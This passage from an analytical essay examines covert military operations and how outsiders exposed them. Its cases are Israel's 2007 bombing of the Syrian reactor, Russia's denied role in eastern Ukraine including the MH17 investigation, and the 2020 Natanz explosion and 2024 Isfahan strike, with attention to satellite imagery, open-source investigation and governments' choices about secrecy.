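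Elliott Abrams, who handled the Middle East on Bush's national security staff, described the same theory in a 2013 article excerpted in Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing* (2018). He added that the Israelis expected the danger to shrink each day that Assad did not acknowledge the attack.

Most of this testimony comes from people looking back on a success, who had reason to remember predicting it. The best evidence is therefore a document from before the raid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018), the pre-mission briefing, which Israel released eleven years later, included an instruction that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the chance of all-out war. Avoiding escalation was therefore already an Israeli motive at the time. These accounts include no comparable document or memoir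 from Assad's side, so his thinking remains guesswork.

### What the three governments said

Syria's state news agency gave the first public account on 6 September. It said that Israeli aircraft had entered Syrian airspace, that air defenses had driven them off, and that they had dropped some munitions in deserted areas without hurting anyone or damaging anything. By Makovsky's account, the strike killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. About three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, and he reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations continued to insist that Israel had bombed nothing.

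Syria named Israel as the attacker within hours but hid what it had lost. This is an unusual form of collusive secrecy. In Korea the governments concealed who was flying the planes, whereas Syria let its public know that Israel had done something but concealed how serious it was. An intrusion over empty desert calls for a much smaller response than the loss of a project that had taken years of work and a good deal of money.

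Israel said nothing officially, and its military censor barred Israeli journalists from reporting the country's role on their own authority. As Lawfare explains, they could publish details only by attributing them to foreign sources, so for years Israeli articles described an Israeli air raid "according to foreign reports". Israeli officials also briefed Egypt and Jordan and urged their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief Russia, which was close to Assad.

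Bush had promised Olmert that the American side would stay "buttoned up". His administration briefed 22 senior members of Congress in September and October and told the rest of Congress nothing. *US Lawmakers Discuss North Korea's Possible Nuclear Ties to Syria* (Robinson, 2008) describes officials declining to comment "in hearing after hearing".

Details leaked to the press during this period, although Abrams remembers it as one without leaks. On 13 September the Washington Post published "N. Korea, Syria May Be at Work on Nuclear Facility", and on 14 October the New York Times reported that Israel had struck a Syrian nuclear project. By then the strike was close to an open secret, although nobody outside government could yet identify the building.

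### Finding the building

David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, ran the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington. He and his colleague Paul Brannan obtained an image of a large stretch of the Euphrates that the satellite company DigitalGlobe had taken on 10 August, four weeks before the raid. They had to search it for a building that nobody had described in detail.

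In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) explain how they narrowed the search. A reactor needs a lot of cooling water, so it was probably near the river. The Washington Post had quoted an official who compared the facility to a North Korean reactor, which gave them a size and shape to look for. ABC News had reported that Israel recruited a spy to photograph the reactor from inside, and Albright and Brannan reasoned that nobody would need one unless a roof already hid the reactor from satellites.

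The institute's analysts found a square building, about 47 meters on each side and roughly 780 meters from the river. What looked like a pump station stood on the bank directly to the west. The building's outer walls were about as long as those at Yongbyon, and the analysts estimated that a reactor of similar design could make about one nuclear weapon's worth of plutonium a year. They gave a draft of their report to the Washington Post on 22 October. Officials and experts who saw the pictures told the newspaper there was a "strong and credible possibility" that this was the target. The institute published the report on 24 October, 48 days after the strike.

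Other people could check the claim almost at once. Google Earth had added new images of eastern Syria on 23 October, and the blog Ogle Earth (2007) found the building in them by measuring seven miles north from a named village, before the institute's own pictures were online. But the Google image was older and did not show the pump station. Albright and Brannan noted that without the pump station, it would have been very hard to guess what the site was for.

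They identified the right site but wrongly thought the building was still too unfinished for a firm comparison with Yongbyon. American officials later said that the reactor had been close to operating in August, and that Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise its outline. Even with better satellites, American government analysts, who had spotted the building in about 2005 or 2006, could not tell what it was until they saw photographs from inside. Investigators could find the site in commercial images once they knew from leaks what to look for, but the images couldn't prove that it was nuclear. As late as February 2008, the investigative journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that there was no evidence of nuclear activity there.

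Syria's clean-up did more to convince people than the building had. On 25 October the Institute for Science and International Security published a second DigitalGlobe image, taken the day before, in which the building was gone. The next day, the institute's *Syria Update II* (2007) reported that Syria had bulldozed part of a nearby hill and buried the foundations under the earth, a detail that two readers had helped to spot. An image from 9 January 2008 showed a new structure going up on the same spot.

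The two DigitalGlobe images, taken 75 days apart, show a standing building and then bare ground, with no bomb damage in either. Syria had flattened what remained in a controlled demolition on 10 October, after working at night and under tarpaulins to hide the wreckage from American satellites. Outsiders inferred the bombing from the haste of the cover-up, because governments don't usually bury the ruins of an empty military building.

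### Washington speaks in 2008 and Israel in 2018

On 24 April 2008 the Bush administration briefed several congressional committees and then the press. Officials showed a video with photographs from inside the reactor and pictures of the ruin, and confirmed that Israel had bombed it. They would not say how they had obtained the interior photographs. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead.

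The officials also explained their silence, and their reasoning resembled the argument in Carson's book. A senior official says in FAS's transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), that if the news had spread and sources had confirmed it, Syria "would feel great pressure to retaliate". He said the risk had since receded. Members of Congress were still furious. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained to The Washington Times (2008) that the administration had withheld the information for eight months and told his committee six hours before it told the public.

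Israel itself stayed silent for another decade, then confirmed the strike on 21 March 2018 and released documents and cockpit video. The military gave no reason for the timing. The Los Angeles Times suggested that Olmert's forthcoming memoir or a wish to warn Iran might explain it. Yadlin told The Jerusalem Post that Assad was by then unlikely to retaliate and that the Israeli press had been pushing since at least 2009 to lift the censorship.

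### Other reasons for the silence

Fear of a wider war explains Israel's behavior well but Syria's less well, because Assad would have wanted to hide the reactor even if Israel had posed no threat to him. Admitting it existed would have revealed that he had broken his agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors would have asked to see the ruins. He refused them access for months, then let a small team in for one day in June 2008, after the clean-up. They still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the site had very likely been a reactor. This motive explains why Syria made the Israeli raid public but not its target. It also fits the Israeli theory, which relied on Assad's wish to hide the reactor.

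A stronger challenge is that Assad may have held back because he was afraid. Abrams reports that an Arab diplomat told the Americans that after the strike Assad was deeply worried about what would come next, including American punishment for letting jihadists pass through Syria to Iraq. Assad also had something to gain from calm, since he agreed to indirect peace talks with Israel that began in February 2008. When Washington announced in April that Israel had destroyed a reactor, he still did nothing. Either the danger had faded with time, as the Israelis predicted, or it had never been great. One case can't show which of these explanations is right. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told Ynet that his analysts had expected an American strike to start a war and that the head of the Mossad had read Assad better. But the Americans never struck, so the analysts' forecast went untested.

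Protecting sources explains only part of the silence. It gave Israel and the United States a reason to hide the photographs and the burglary or hacking that produced them, but Israel could have admitted to the bombing without revealing how it chose the target.

The United States also had its talks with North Korea to consider. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was trying to save the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear program, argued for honoring Israel's request for silence, and Makovsky writes that she prevailed. By April the talks had become a reason for disclosure, because officials hoped it would push North Korea to account fully for its nuclear activities. Since the American silence had served both Israel and the talks, it is impossible to say how long it would have lasted for Israel's sake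 alone.

Keeping quiet may also have spared Israel criticism, by leaving governments with little information to react to. Its bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had caused an international outcry, while the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor* describes a near-total lack of criticism in 2007.

Israel and Syria may even have struck a bargain. *An attack on a Syrian reactor*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, says Olmert reportedly sent a message through the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, urging Assad not to publicize the attack and promising Israeli restraint in return. If so, this was a rare case of rivals explicitly proposing joint silence. Makovsky confirms that Olmert briefed Erdogan in London on 23 October but mentions no such message. By then, both sides had already kept quiet for weeks without one.

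### The stages, and what has changed

Attribution came early in this case, and the attacker's acknowledgement came more than ten years after everything else:

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 6 September 2007 | Syria announced an Israeli intrusion |
| Attributed | 6 September 2007 | Syria blamed Israel; American officials confirmed it on 24 April 2008 |
| Located | 24 October 2007 | Albright and Brannan published the probable site |
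| Shown to have done damage | 25 October 2007 | The institute showed that the building was gone; American pictures of the ruin followed in April 2008 |
| Acknowledged | 21 March 2018 | Israel admitted the strike; Syria had admitted only to the loss of an unused building |

The most important period of secrecy for Israel was the 48 days before anyone outside government located the building. Abrams recalls that the chance of a clash faded over a matter of weeks, so Assad was under the least outside scrutiny when the danger was greatest. Scrutiny was limited because few commercial satellites were in orbit in 2007, and they rarely photographed a given patch of Syrian desert unless a customer asked. The site was also far from any city, and a passer-by who saw the flash would have had little social media on which to post a video.

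Today the ruin, which stood for 34 days before the demolition, would be much harder to hide. A 47-meter building is about 16 pixels across in Planet's daily three-meter-resolution images, enough for an analyst to notice a collapsed roof on the next clear day. It would be nearly five pixels across even in the free Sentinel-2 images. Somebody would still have to look in the right place, but Syria's announcement would have prompted dozens of people to start searching that morning.

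Faster discovery would not necessarily have forced Assad to retaliate. From late October 2007, anyone with an internet connection could see the site and read that it had been a reactor, yet for the next six months he kept denying it and did not retaliate. By late October, however, he had already let seven weeks pass since the strike. His choice would have been harder if he had faced the same pictures the day after the strike, with the wreckage still uncovered.

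## Russian forces in eastern Ukraine, 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Russia denied that its army was fighting in eastern Ukraine, but Ukraine, the United States and NATO publicly accused it, and open-source investigators collected the evidence. Israel and the United States had helped Syria in 2007 by keeping quiet about what Israel had bombed there.

The war began in the spring of 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea, when armed groups seized government buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions on the Russian border. By mid-August Ukraine's army had nearly surrounded the groups. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Czuperski, Herbst and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that Russia then sent in about four thousand regular troops, who defeated the Ukrainians within a couple of weeks. In February 2015 Russian-backed forces took the railway town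 of Debaltseve, three days after a ceasefire negotiated in Minsk took effect.

Moscow called the fighting a civil war. President Vladimir Putin admitted that some Russians had gone to fight, but he said they were volunteers. To refute him, investigators therefore had to find serving Russian soldiers, or weapons that only the Russian army used.

### One soldier's photograph

On 23 February 2015, Bato Dambayev, a soldier from Buryatia in Siberia, posted a new profile picture on VKontakte, a Russian social network. It showed him standing on sandbags with a rifle, wearing a white armband and no Russian insignia, as a separatist volunteer might. He soon deleted it, but other users had saved copies.

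Simon Ostrovsky, a VICE News reporter who worked with the Atlantic Council's team, says in NPR's *Snapshot Sleuthing Confirms Russian Military Presence In Ukraine* (2015) that they chose Dambayev because one of his pictures seemed to come from a battlefield and looked unlike everything else he had posted.

Investigators first had to find where a photo was taken. Phones can attach coordinates to a picture, but these tags are often missing or wrong. An Instagram tag put another soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, in Ukraine, and people online shared his selfie as proof of an invasion. Bellingcat's *Geolocating Stanislav Tarasov* (2015) matched the angles of the roofs and the order and spacing of the houses behind him to satellite images of Pavlovka, a village on the Russian side of the border. Czuperski and colleagues concluded that Dambayev's photo was taken at a checkpoint on the eastern edge of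 Vuhlehirsk, a Ukrainian town near Debaltseve, with the camera facing northwest.

That placed him in Ukraine but didn't show that he was a serving soldier. Bellingcat's *How These Adorable Puppies Exposed Russian Involvement in Ukraine* (2015) notes that at least one man from Buryatia was fighting there as a genuine volunteer. But Dambayev had also posted pictures of himself in Russian army uniform. The Atlantic Council's team identified his unit as the 37th Motorized Infantry Brigade from Kyakhta, in Buryatia, and Ostrovsky confirmed that he was enlisted.

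Another of his pictures shows him with a husky puppy at Kuzminsky, a camp in Russia 46 kilometers from the border. Men from the 5th Tank Brigade had posed there with the same puppy and a second one, and Bellingcat recognized both by the patterns of their fur. The puppies lived at the camp that winter, so the pictures can be roughly dated as well as located. A wounded crewman from the tank brigade told the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta that soldiers from Kyakhta had crossed the border with him to fight at Debaltseve.

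Finally, the investigators compared the soldiers' pictures with satellite images. An image from August 2013 shows no camp at Kuzminsky, and later ones show a large camp with military vehicles. This confirmed that the army had built up its forces near the border after the crisis began, but no satellite image shows Dambayev crossing it. The conclusion that he crossed depends on the checkpoint photograph, so Ostrovsky went to the site. In VICE News' *Russia Denies That Its Soldiers Are in Ukraine*, he describes following Dambayev's pictures for 4,000 miles, from Siberia to the checkpoint, and photographing the same spots. He also telephoned Dambayev, who denied everything.

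Separatist leaders said that some serving Russian soldiers were spending their leave in Ukraine, and a photograph can't show whether a soldier is on leave. But soldiers on leave can't take army tanks with them, and investigators found T-72B3 tanks, a modernized model that Ukraine did not have, in use near Debaltseve. They also matched individual vehicles on both sides of the border. One self-propelled howitzer appeared in a video from the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don in July 2014 and in Al Jazeera footage from Ukraine that September, with the same white blotch on its turret and the same hand-painted railway marking.

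Soldiers' deaths were harder to hide than vehicles. In August 2014 the wife of Leonid Kichatkin, a paratrooper from Pskov, announced his funeral on his VKontakte page. When journalists called, a woman claiming to be his wife said he was alive and passed the phone to a man who claimed to be him. The funeral took place the next day.

### The launcher that shot down MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Photographs and videos of a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile launcher, appeared online from separatist territory the same day. Bellingcat was only days old, but Ukraine's list of exhibits for a later case at the International Court of Justice (2018) includes a Bellingcat article dated 17 July that geolocated the launcher, and another from the following day.

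The investigators then turned to earlier footage. In late June, Russian bystanders had filmed a military convoy driving towards the border, and Bellingcat's *Stunt Geolocation* (2015) describes how the investigators followed it from one clip to the next. One Buk in the convoy had the same dents in its side skirt and traces of a worn number as the launcher seen in Ukraine. The convoy belonged to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk.

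*Putin's Undeclared War*, a Bellingcat study (Case and Anders, 2016), notes that the official Dutch-led Joint Investigation Team had by then largely confirmed the open-source findings on the downing of Flight MH17. The team concluded that the missile came from a field south of Snizhne, and that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there afterwards. In 2018 the team also identified the launcher as belonging to Russia's 53rd Brigade.

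In terms of the five stages, outsiders noticed the crash and saw the damage at once, located the launch site within days and traced the launcher to a Russian brigade within about two years. Russia has never acknowledged any part in the shootdown, and outsiders couldn't establish who ordered the launch. In 2023 the Joint Investigation Team reported strong indications that Putin had personally approved supplying the Buk, but it lacked enough evidence to prosecute and suspended its work.

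### Reading craters

During the summer of 2014, Ukrainian officials reported more than 120 artillery attacks from Russian territory. An analyst who measures enough shell craters can draw a line back to the firing position. A shell that lands at a low angle throws soil to either side of its path, and one that lands steeply leaves a rough triangle that widens towards the gun.

Bellingcat's *Origin of Artillery Attacks* (2015) traced craters back to firing positions at a few sites. Near Gukovo, a Russian border town, lines drawn from a crater field about 15 kilometers away led to within 300 meters of visible firing positions. Local people had posted videos of rockets taking off from one of the firing sites, and a Russian journalist who visited found rocket caps there.

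Case and Anders set out to count the attacks along the whole border of the war zone. They searched satellite images by hand, mostly in Google Earth, and looked at 2,254 possible sites. Two analysts judged each possible firing position, and a third gave an opinion when they disagreed. This left 279 likely positions, of which 149 showed signs of firing, such as the scorched streaks that rocket launchers leave. Of these, 137 were inside Russia. The other 12 were just inside Ukraine, with tracks leading back to the Russian border.

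The investigators found 408 crater fields on the Ukrainian side with lines of fire that crossed the border. They couldn't measure thousands of craters, so they measured five in each field. They allowed an error of 6 degrees to either side, which turned each line of fire into a cone. They linked a crater field to a firing position only if each lay inside the other's cone and the dates of the images were compatible. They linked 133 firing positions with 136 crater fields this way.

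The individual links are less certain than the totals. The average distance between linked sites was 18.4 kilometers, and at that distance a 12-degree cone is nearly 4 kilometers wide, which is enough to contain several firing positions. The procedure produced 232 links among those 269 sites, so many sites have more than one possible match. Case and Anders call the links only "potential". Some crater fields can't be attributed at all. West of the village of Marynivka, for example, the craters pointed towards Russia, but a Ukrainian camp lay in the same direction.

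The evidence that Russia fired across the border is much stronger. Of the 408 crater fields, 127 were within 3 kilometers of the border, while the common Grad rocket launcher and the standard howitzer can't hit anything closer than about 4 kilometers. Mortars can, and may account for some of these fields, but it would be hard to explain all 127 that way. The count of 149 attacks is a minimum, because grass grows back and the satellites passed only occasionally. On 23 July, a soldier boasted on VKontakte, "Been shelling Ukraine all night", from the same area as one of the howitzer positions.

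### What the courts found

On 17 November 2022, a Dutch court in The Hague convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, all tried in their absence, of murdering everyone on board MH17, and acquitted a third Russian. It found that a Buk missile fired from the field near Snizhne had brought down the plane, and that Russia had exercised overall control over the Donetsk separatists since mid-May 2014. The judges' evidence included intercepted phone calls and missile fragments from the wreckage, so their verdict did more than repeat what Bellingcat had published.

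In a decision published in January 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had effectively controlled the separatist areas since 11 May 2014, that Russian troops were there in large numbers by August at the latest, and that Russia had carried out artillery attacks at the separatists' request. On 9 July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for shooting down MH17, a judgment the Kremlin called void.

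These rulings support the investigators on the main points, but they came between eight and eleven years after the events, so governments had to decide what to do before any court had confirmed the evidence.

### What exposure changed

Russian officials changed their explanations several times but kept denying that Russia had sent regular troops to Ukraine. In August 2014, when Ukraine captured Russian paratroopers, Moscow said they had crossed the border by accident. That month the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, dismissed satellite images of Russian troop movements as "just images from computer games", and in January 2015 he said that nobody could present any facts. On 16 April, when pictures like Dambayev's were already circulating, Putin said "outright and unequivocally" that there were no Russian troops in Ukraine. That December he partly conceded the point, saying Russia had never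 denied that people there were carrying out certain military tasks, but he still insisted they were not regular troops. Russia did not openly send in its army until February 2022.

Crimea shows that evidence did not determine when Putin would admit something. He at first denied that the unmarked soldiers there were Russian. He took credit for the operation after Russia had annexed the peninsula and the annexation had proved popular, most openly in a television documentary in March 2015.

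VICE News suggests two reasons for the longer denial over eastern Ukraine. An intervention needed approval from Russia's upper house of parliament, which had not given it. The denial also let the Kremlin present Western sanctions as unprovoked, and most Russians believed this. Both reasons applied even if foreign governments did not believe the denial.

The European Union imposed sanctions on Russian banking, oil and arms at the end of July 2014, two weeks after the loss of MH17, and tightened them in September after the August offensive. Most of the detailed open-source studies came out in 2015 and 2016, so they can't have caused the sanctions, though they may have made them harder to lift. Czuperski and colleagues wanted Western governments to use such evidence to justify extending the sanctions, but conceded that they had hurt the Russian economy without stopping the flow of troops and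 weapons.

They also complained that Western leaders often avoided calling the conflict Russia's war and spoke of the separatists as if they were independent. On 28 August 2014 President Obama accused Russia of an "incursion" but did not use the word "invasion" when a reporter suggested it. The EU's sanctions law referred to Russia's actions "destabilising the situation in Ukraine". The second Minsk agreement, which Russia signed, called for the withdrawal of "all foreign armed formations" without specifying whose they were.

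The simplest explanation for this vagueness is that France and Germany needed Russia to take part in the negotiations, which it had joined as a mediator and not as a party to the war. Leaders may also have wanted to avoid pressure to arm Ukraine, which would fit Carson's account of how governments manage their hawks. In either case, they could describe Russia's actions in milder terms without hiding them.

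### Why this was not collusive secrecy

Russia's role in eastern Ukraine was an open secret because Moscow would not acknowledge it. The case is better described as contested denial, in which one government denies an act while others openly accuse it and publish evidence. It was not collusive secrecy, because Russia's rivals did not keep quiet.

On 27 July 2014, American officials released satellite images of attacks from Russia. A month later, NATO published pictures of Russian artillery inside Ukraine, taken by the commercial company DigitalGlobe. In March 2015, the commander of the US Army in Europe estimated that 12,000 Russian soldiers were in Ukraine. That May, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, told reporters that the alliance knew of Russia's presence from its own intelligence and from open sources (Strategic Study India, 2015). Washington withheld some information, including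 the satellite data it said had recorded the launch of the missile that hit MH17, but it was not trying to hide Russia's involvement.

Carson's theory helps to explain the difference from Korea. Soviet pilots there were killing Americans, and publicity would have brought demands for revenge. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers were killing Ukrainians, so Western leaders could accuse Moscow without facing demands to avenge their own dead. Ukraine also had every reason to tell the world who was attacking it, and would have done so even if Washington had wanted to stay silent.

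Moscow's denial may still have helped limit the war by signaling that Russia did not want an open fight with NATO. But Western governments had no plans to send troops anyway, so it is hard to say what the denial prevented.

### Phones and posts

Russia tried to hide its soldiers from the start. Crews painted over the numbers on their tanks on the train from Siberia, and commanders ordered men to remove their insignia and hand in their phones before crossing the border. Dambayev's picture exists because he broke that rule. The state also targeted people who might report on the soldiers. On 28 May 2015, nearly three weeks before VICE released its film about Dambayev, Putin made military deaths in peacetime "special operations" a state secret. Ostrovsky told NPR that security officers came to his hotel within hours of his call to Dambayev and harassed him until he left the country.

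In 2019 Russia put the restrictions on soldiers into law. The law banned them from carrying on duty any device that could take pictures and connect to the internet, and from posting or telling journalists about their service, units or comrades. It was aimed at the kind of material that had exposed Dambayev and the 5th Tank Brigade.

The law could not keep bystanders, who had filmed the Buk convoy in 2014, from sharing what they saw. Engelsberg Ideas' *Democratised and declassified* describes a TikTok video from 5 February 2022, filmed by a man walking his dog in a Russian town a few hours' drive from Ukraine, that shows missiles passing along a snowy street. Some soldiers also disobeyed the law. In January 2023, after a Ukrainian strike on a barracks in Makiivka killed 89 soldiers by Moscow's count, the Russian defense ministry said the main cause was that the men had been using their phones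 despite the ban.

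## Sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and the strike near Isfahan in 2024

Most of the detailed studies of Russia's role in Ukraine came out months after the fighting they described. After two later attacks inside Iran, outsiders identified the target within days, while Iranian officials were still playing the attack down. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at the Natanz nuclear site, and on 19 April 2024 a strike hit an air-defense radar near the city of Isfahan. Iran eventually admitted serious damage and sabotage at Natanz. It denied that the strike near Isfahan had hit anything, and Israel, the presumed attacker, did not officially claim it.

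### A fire in a shed

Natanz is Iran's main site for enriching uranium, which it does by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in centrifuges housed in underground halls. Saboteurs had struck there before. According to DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran’s disinformation apparatus* (2020), Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, disabled about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009.

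News of the 2020 explosion first came in an email to journalists at the BBC's Persian service. The senders called themselves the Homeland Cheetahs, a previously unknown group, and said they were dissidents inside Iran's security forces who had blown up a facility at Natanz at about 2 a.m. In BBC's *Iran blasts* (2020), a journalist describes the email and a search of Iranian news agencies and social media that found no mention of an attack.

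Several hours later Iran's Atomic Energy Organization announced an "incident" at an unfinished "industrial shed". Its spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said enrichment was continuing as before. But he and the head of the organization rushed to the site, and Iranian state media released pictures of a two-story brick building with scorch marks, a ruined roof and a door that seemed to have come off its hinges. An American fire-tracking satellite had recorded a fire in the northwest corner of the compound at around 2 a.m., which matched the time in the email (Gambrell 2020, *AP report*).

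Two analysts identified the building that same day. Fabian Hinz, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, compared satellite images with an Iranian state television program about a new centrifuge plant. David Albright, whose institute had found the Syrian reactor in 2007, already had a report on the plant because his staff had followed its construction in satellite images. Both concluded that the "shed" was the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center, where technicians assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran had inaugurated the center in 2018.

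This was much faster than the search for the Syrian building. Satellites had improved by 2020, but preparation probably mattered more, because both analysts had a known building to check against the fire. On 3 July Hinz's center annotated an image from Planet. According to Global News' *Iran says it won’t reveal cause of fire near nuclear site* (2020), the image seemed to show damage to half of the building. Iran's own photographs were genuine but understated the damage. Iran Times (2020) reports that about three quarters of the building had burned, and that the photographer had stood to the northeast while the worst damage was at the northwest corner.

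### What Iran admitted

Iran's account changed within days. On 3 July a spokesman for the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, said the authorities knew the cause but would announce it "at the appropriate time". On 5 July Kamalvandi admitted "significant damage" that could slow the production of advanced centrifuges, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility* (2020) reports. By then he described the building as full of advanced equipment and precision measuring devices, according to *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020). Iranian officials predicted a delay of months, while some outside experts expected one or two years.

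The images probably brought this admission forward. Kamalvandi spoke three days after analysts had named the building and two days after Planet's image. But the images may not have forced the admission, because the IAEA also monitored Natanz and its inspectors were likely to learn of the loss anyway. Iran's own pictures had also already cast doubt on the shed story. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have kept to its first account without the images.

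The images can explain even less of what Iran said about the cause. On 7 July Nour News, an outlet close to the Supreme National Security Council, called the explosion "a deliberate attack", but three days later the foreign ministry said it was too early to confirm anything, according to the Arms Control Association. The Atomic Energy Organization confirmed sabotage only on 23 August. It cited its security investigators, and Rudaw's *Iran says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020) quotes Kamalvandi as saying that officials would explain the method "in due course". Nothing visible from orbit had settled the question in the meantime. (Iran revised its story in a similar way in 2021, when it first claimed to have foiled an attack on a centrifuge-parts plant at Karaj and later, as Israel Hayom (2021) reports, blamed Israel for carrying one out.)

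Officials were most careful about naming the attacker. On the day of the fire, IRNA, Iran's state news agency, published a commentary that raised the possibility of Israeli or American sabotage without accusing either country. It said Iran had so far tried to prevent "intensifying crises", but that this strategy should change if its enemies crossed red lines. This is close to the motive Carson attributes to governments that keep a rival's secret, but a news agency's commentary is weak evidence of what Iran's leaders thought.

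Israel was equally vague. Its defense minister said Israel was not "necessarily" behind every mysterious incident in Iran, and its foreign minister said Israel's actions there were "better left unsaid". An unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence official told the New York Times that Israel was responsible.

Iran threatened to respond if it found that a foreign state had attacked it, but it did not openly attack Israel. DFRLab reports that observers took Iran's refusal to name a culprit as a sign that it did not want to retaliate, at least in the short term. Iran may have responded covertly. The BBC notes that earlier, in the spring, Israel had foiled a cyberattack on its water system that was widely attributed to Iran. Days later, a cyberattack paralyzed a major Iranian port. Western intelligence sources suspected Israel, while Iranian officials blamed power shortages.

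Outsiders could see construction. The head of Iran's nuclear agency promised to rebuild the plant in "the heart of the mountains", and a New York Times investigation republished by the Deccan Herald later found new tunnel entrances under a ridge near the site.

### An attacker who wanted an audience

The Homeland Cheetahs said they had chosen a building above ground so that Iran could not deny the damage. If the real attackers wrote that, they wanted the damage to be public, whereas Israel had left Assad a "zone of denial" at al-Kibar. They also wanted to hide their own identity, and a fictitious group of dissidents would serve both purposes.

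The BBC's journalist thought whoever wrote the statement must have known about the explosion in advance, because the statement and the accompanying video would have taken hours or days to prepare. Their identity is unclear. The video called the site Kashan, after a nearby city, though Iranians always call it Natanz. One message used the vocabulary of an exiled opposition group that denied involvement. Meir Javedanfar, who teaches Iranian politics in Israel, told the Associated Press that the video might come from a foreign intelligence agency or even from the Iranian government, looking for a pretext for a crackdown.

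The attackers may have chosen the plant for reasons other than its visibility. It was critical to the mass production of advanced centrifuges, so anyone trying to slow the program had enough reason to bomb it.

### What a burnt roof can show

Albright's institute published two reports on the explosion on consecutive days, and the change between them shows how much overhead images can establish. In the first, *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) used images from 4 and 5 July to argue that the main hall was probably beyond repair. They saw signs of one large detonation, with a possible crater at the northwest corner, and thought it "may well have involved an explosives device".

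Maxar then released a sharper image, taken on 8 July. The analysts combined it with the earlier images taken from different angles to make a three-dimensional view, much as the brain combines the views from two eyes. A raised object shifts position between the images more than the ground around it does, so an analyst can tell a heap from a hole.

*Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) used a better image, in which the "crater" looked more like a pile of rubble. It moved the likely center of the blast to just inside the building and noted something below ground level that could be a gas pipeline. The analysts were now less sure of the cause and listed three possibilities: a gas accident, a planted bomb, and a cyberattack that caused a leak that later caught fire. A week later, in *Explosion at Natanz*, the policy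 analyst Rouhi (2020) still listed dissidents, a foreign cyberattack and an accident among the theories in circulation, although she thought the circumstantial evidence pointed to Israel and the United States.

More satellites would not have shown which of the three causes was correct, because they photograph only the outside of a building. The evidence that could distinguish the causes was in the fragments on the floor, the control computers and the delivery records. Even if a satellite had photographed Natanz every minute for a year, a truck carrying a bomb hidden in equipment would have looked like any other truck. If analysts had found the bomb, they would still have had to trace it through suppliers to whoever ordered it.

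People who knew, or claimed to know, how the 2020 attack was carried out later described it publicly. In April 2021, a day after another explosion at Natanz, the Iranian nuclear official Fereydoon Abbasi said on television that the 2020 bomb had been inside a heavy table for balancing centrifuges. According to MEMRI (2021), he added that an ordinary X-ray scan could not have found the explosives. A few months later Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of the Mossad, came close to admitting in an Israeli television interview that his agency had carried out both attacks. According to the program, a saboteur had supplied the Iranians with a marble centrifuge base packed with explosives. In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, an Iranian vice president and former foreign minister, said that Iran's nuclear agency had bought a centrifuge platform in which the Israelis had installed explosives.

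These accounts may mix up two operations. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* links Zarif's remark to the April 2021 attack, while Abbasi was talking about 2020. The speakers also had their own purposes. Zarif was arguing that sanctions force Iran to buy through middlemen whom Israel can infiltrate, and Cohen was looking back on his career. Still, Iranian and Israeli officials have little reason to invent the same story, and a bomb in the equipment fits the finding that the blast began inside the building.

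### A radar near Isfahan

By April 2024 Israel and Iran were attacking each other more openly. On 1 April a strike on Iran's embassy complex in Damascus, which Iran blamed on Israel, killed two Iranian generals. On 13 April Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Early on 19 April, air defenses opened fire over Iran, and the government grounded commercial flights across much of the country.

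The target was a Russian-made S-300 air-defense battery at an air base about 20 kilometers northeast of Isfahan. The battery consisted of missile launchers and a truck-mounted radar that guided the missiles, and it helped protect the nuclear sites at Isfahan and Natanz.

An Umbra radar satellite imaged the base at 10:18 that morning. CNN found no large craters or ruined buildings, as summarized in Iran International's *No Extensive Damage Esfahan Air base In Satellite Images*. This was accurate but of limited use, because the target was a vehicle. Radar images also can't show changes of color such as burn marks, as a BBC Verify article republished by The Namibian explains, and CNN warned that checking for burns would require ordinary photographs.

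BBC Verify had an Umbra image of the battery from 15 April to compare with the new pictures. By 21 April it had found probable damage to part of the system, according to The Financial Express' *Damage seen at Isfahan air base after Israeli attack* (2024). On 21 April a journalist from Iran International, an opposition channel, posted before-and-after photographs of the site. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, told Iran International (2024) that an image taken on 20 April clearly showed the radar destroyed. On 22 April Planet photographed burn marks around the radar.

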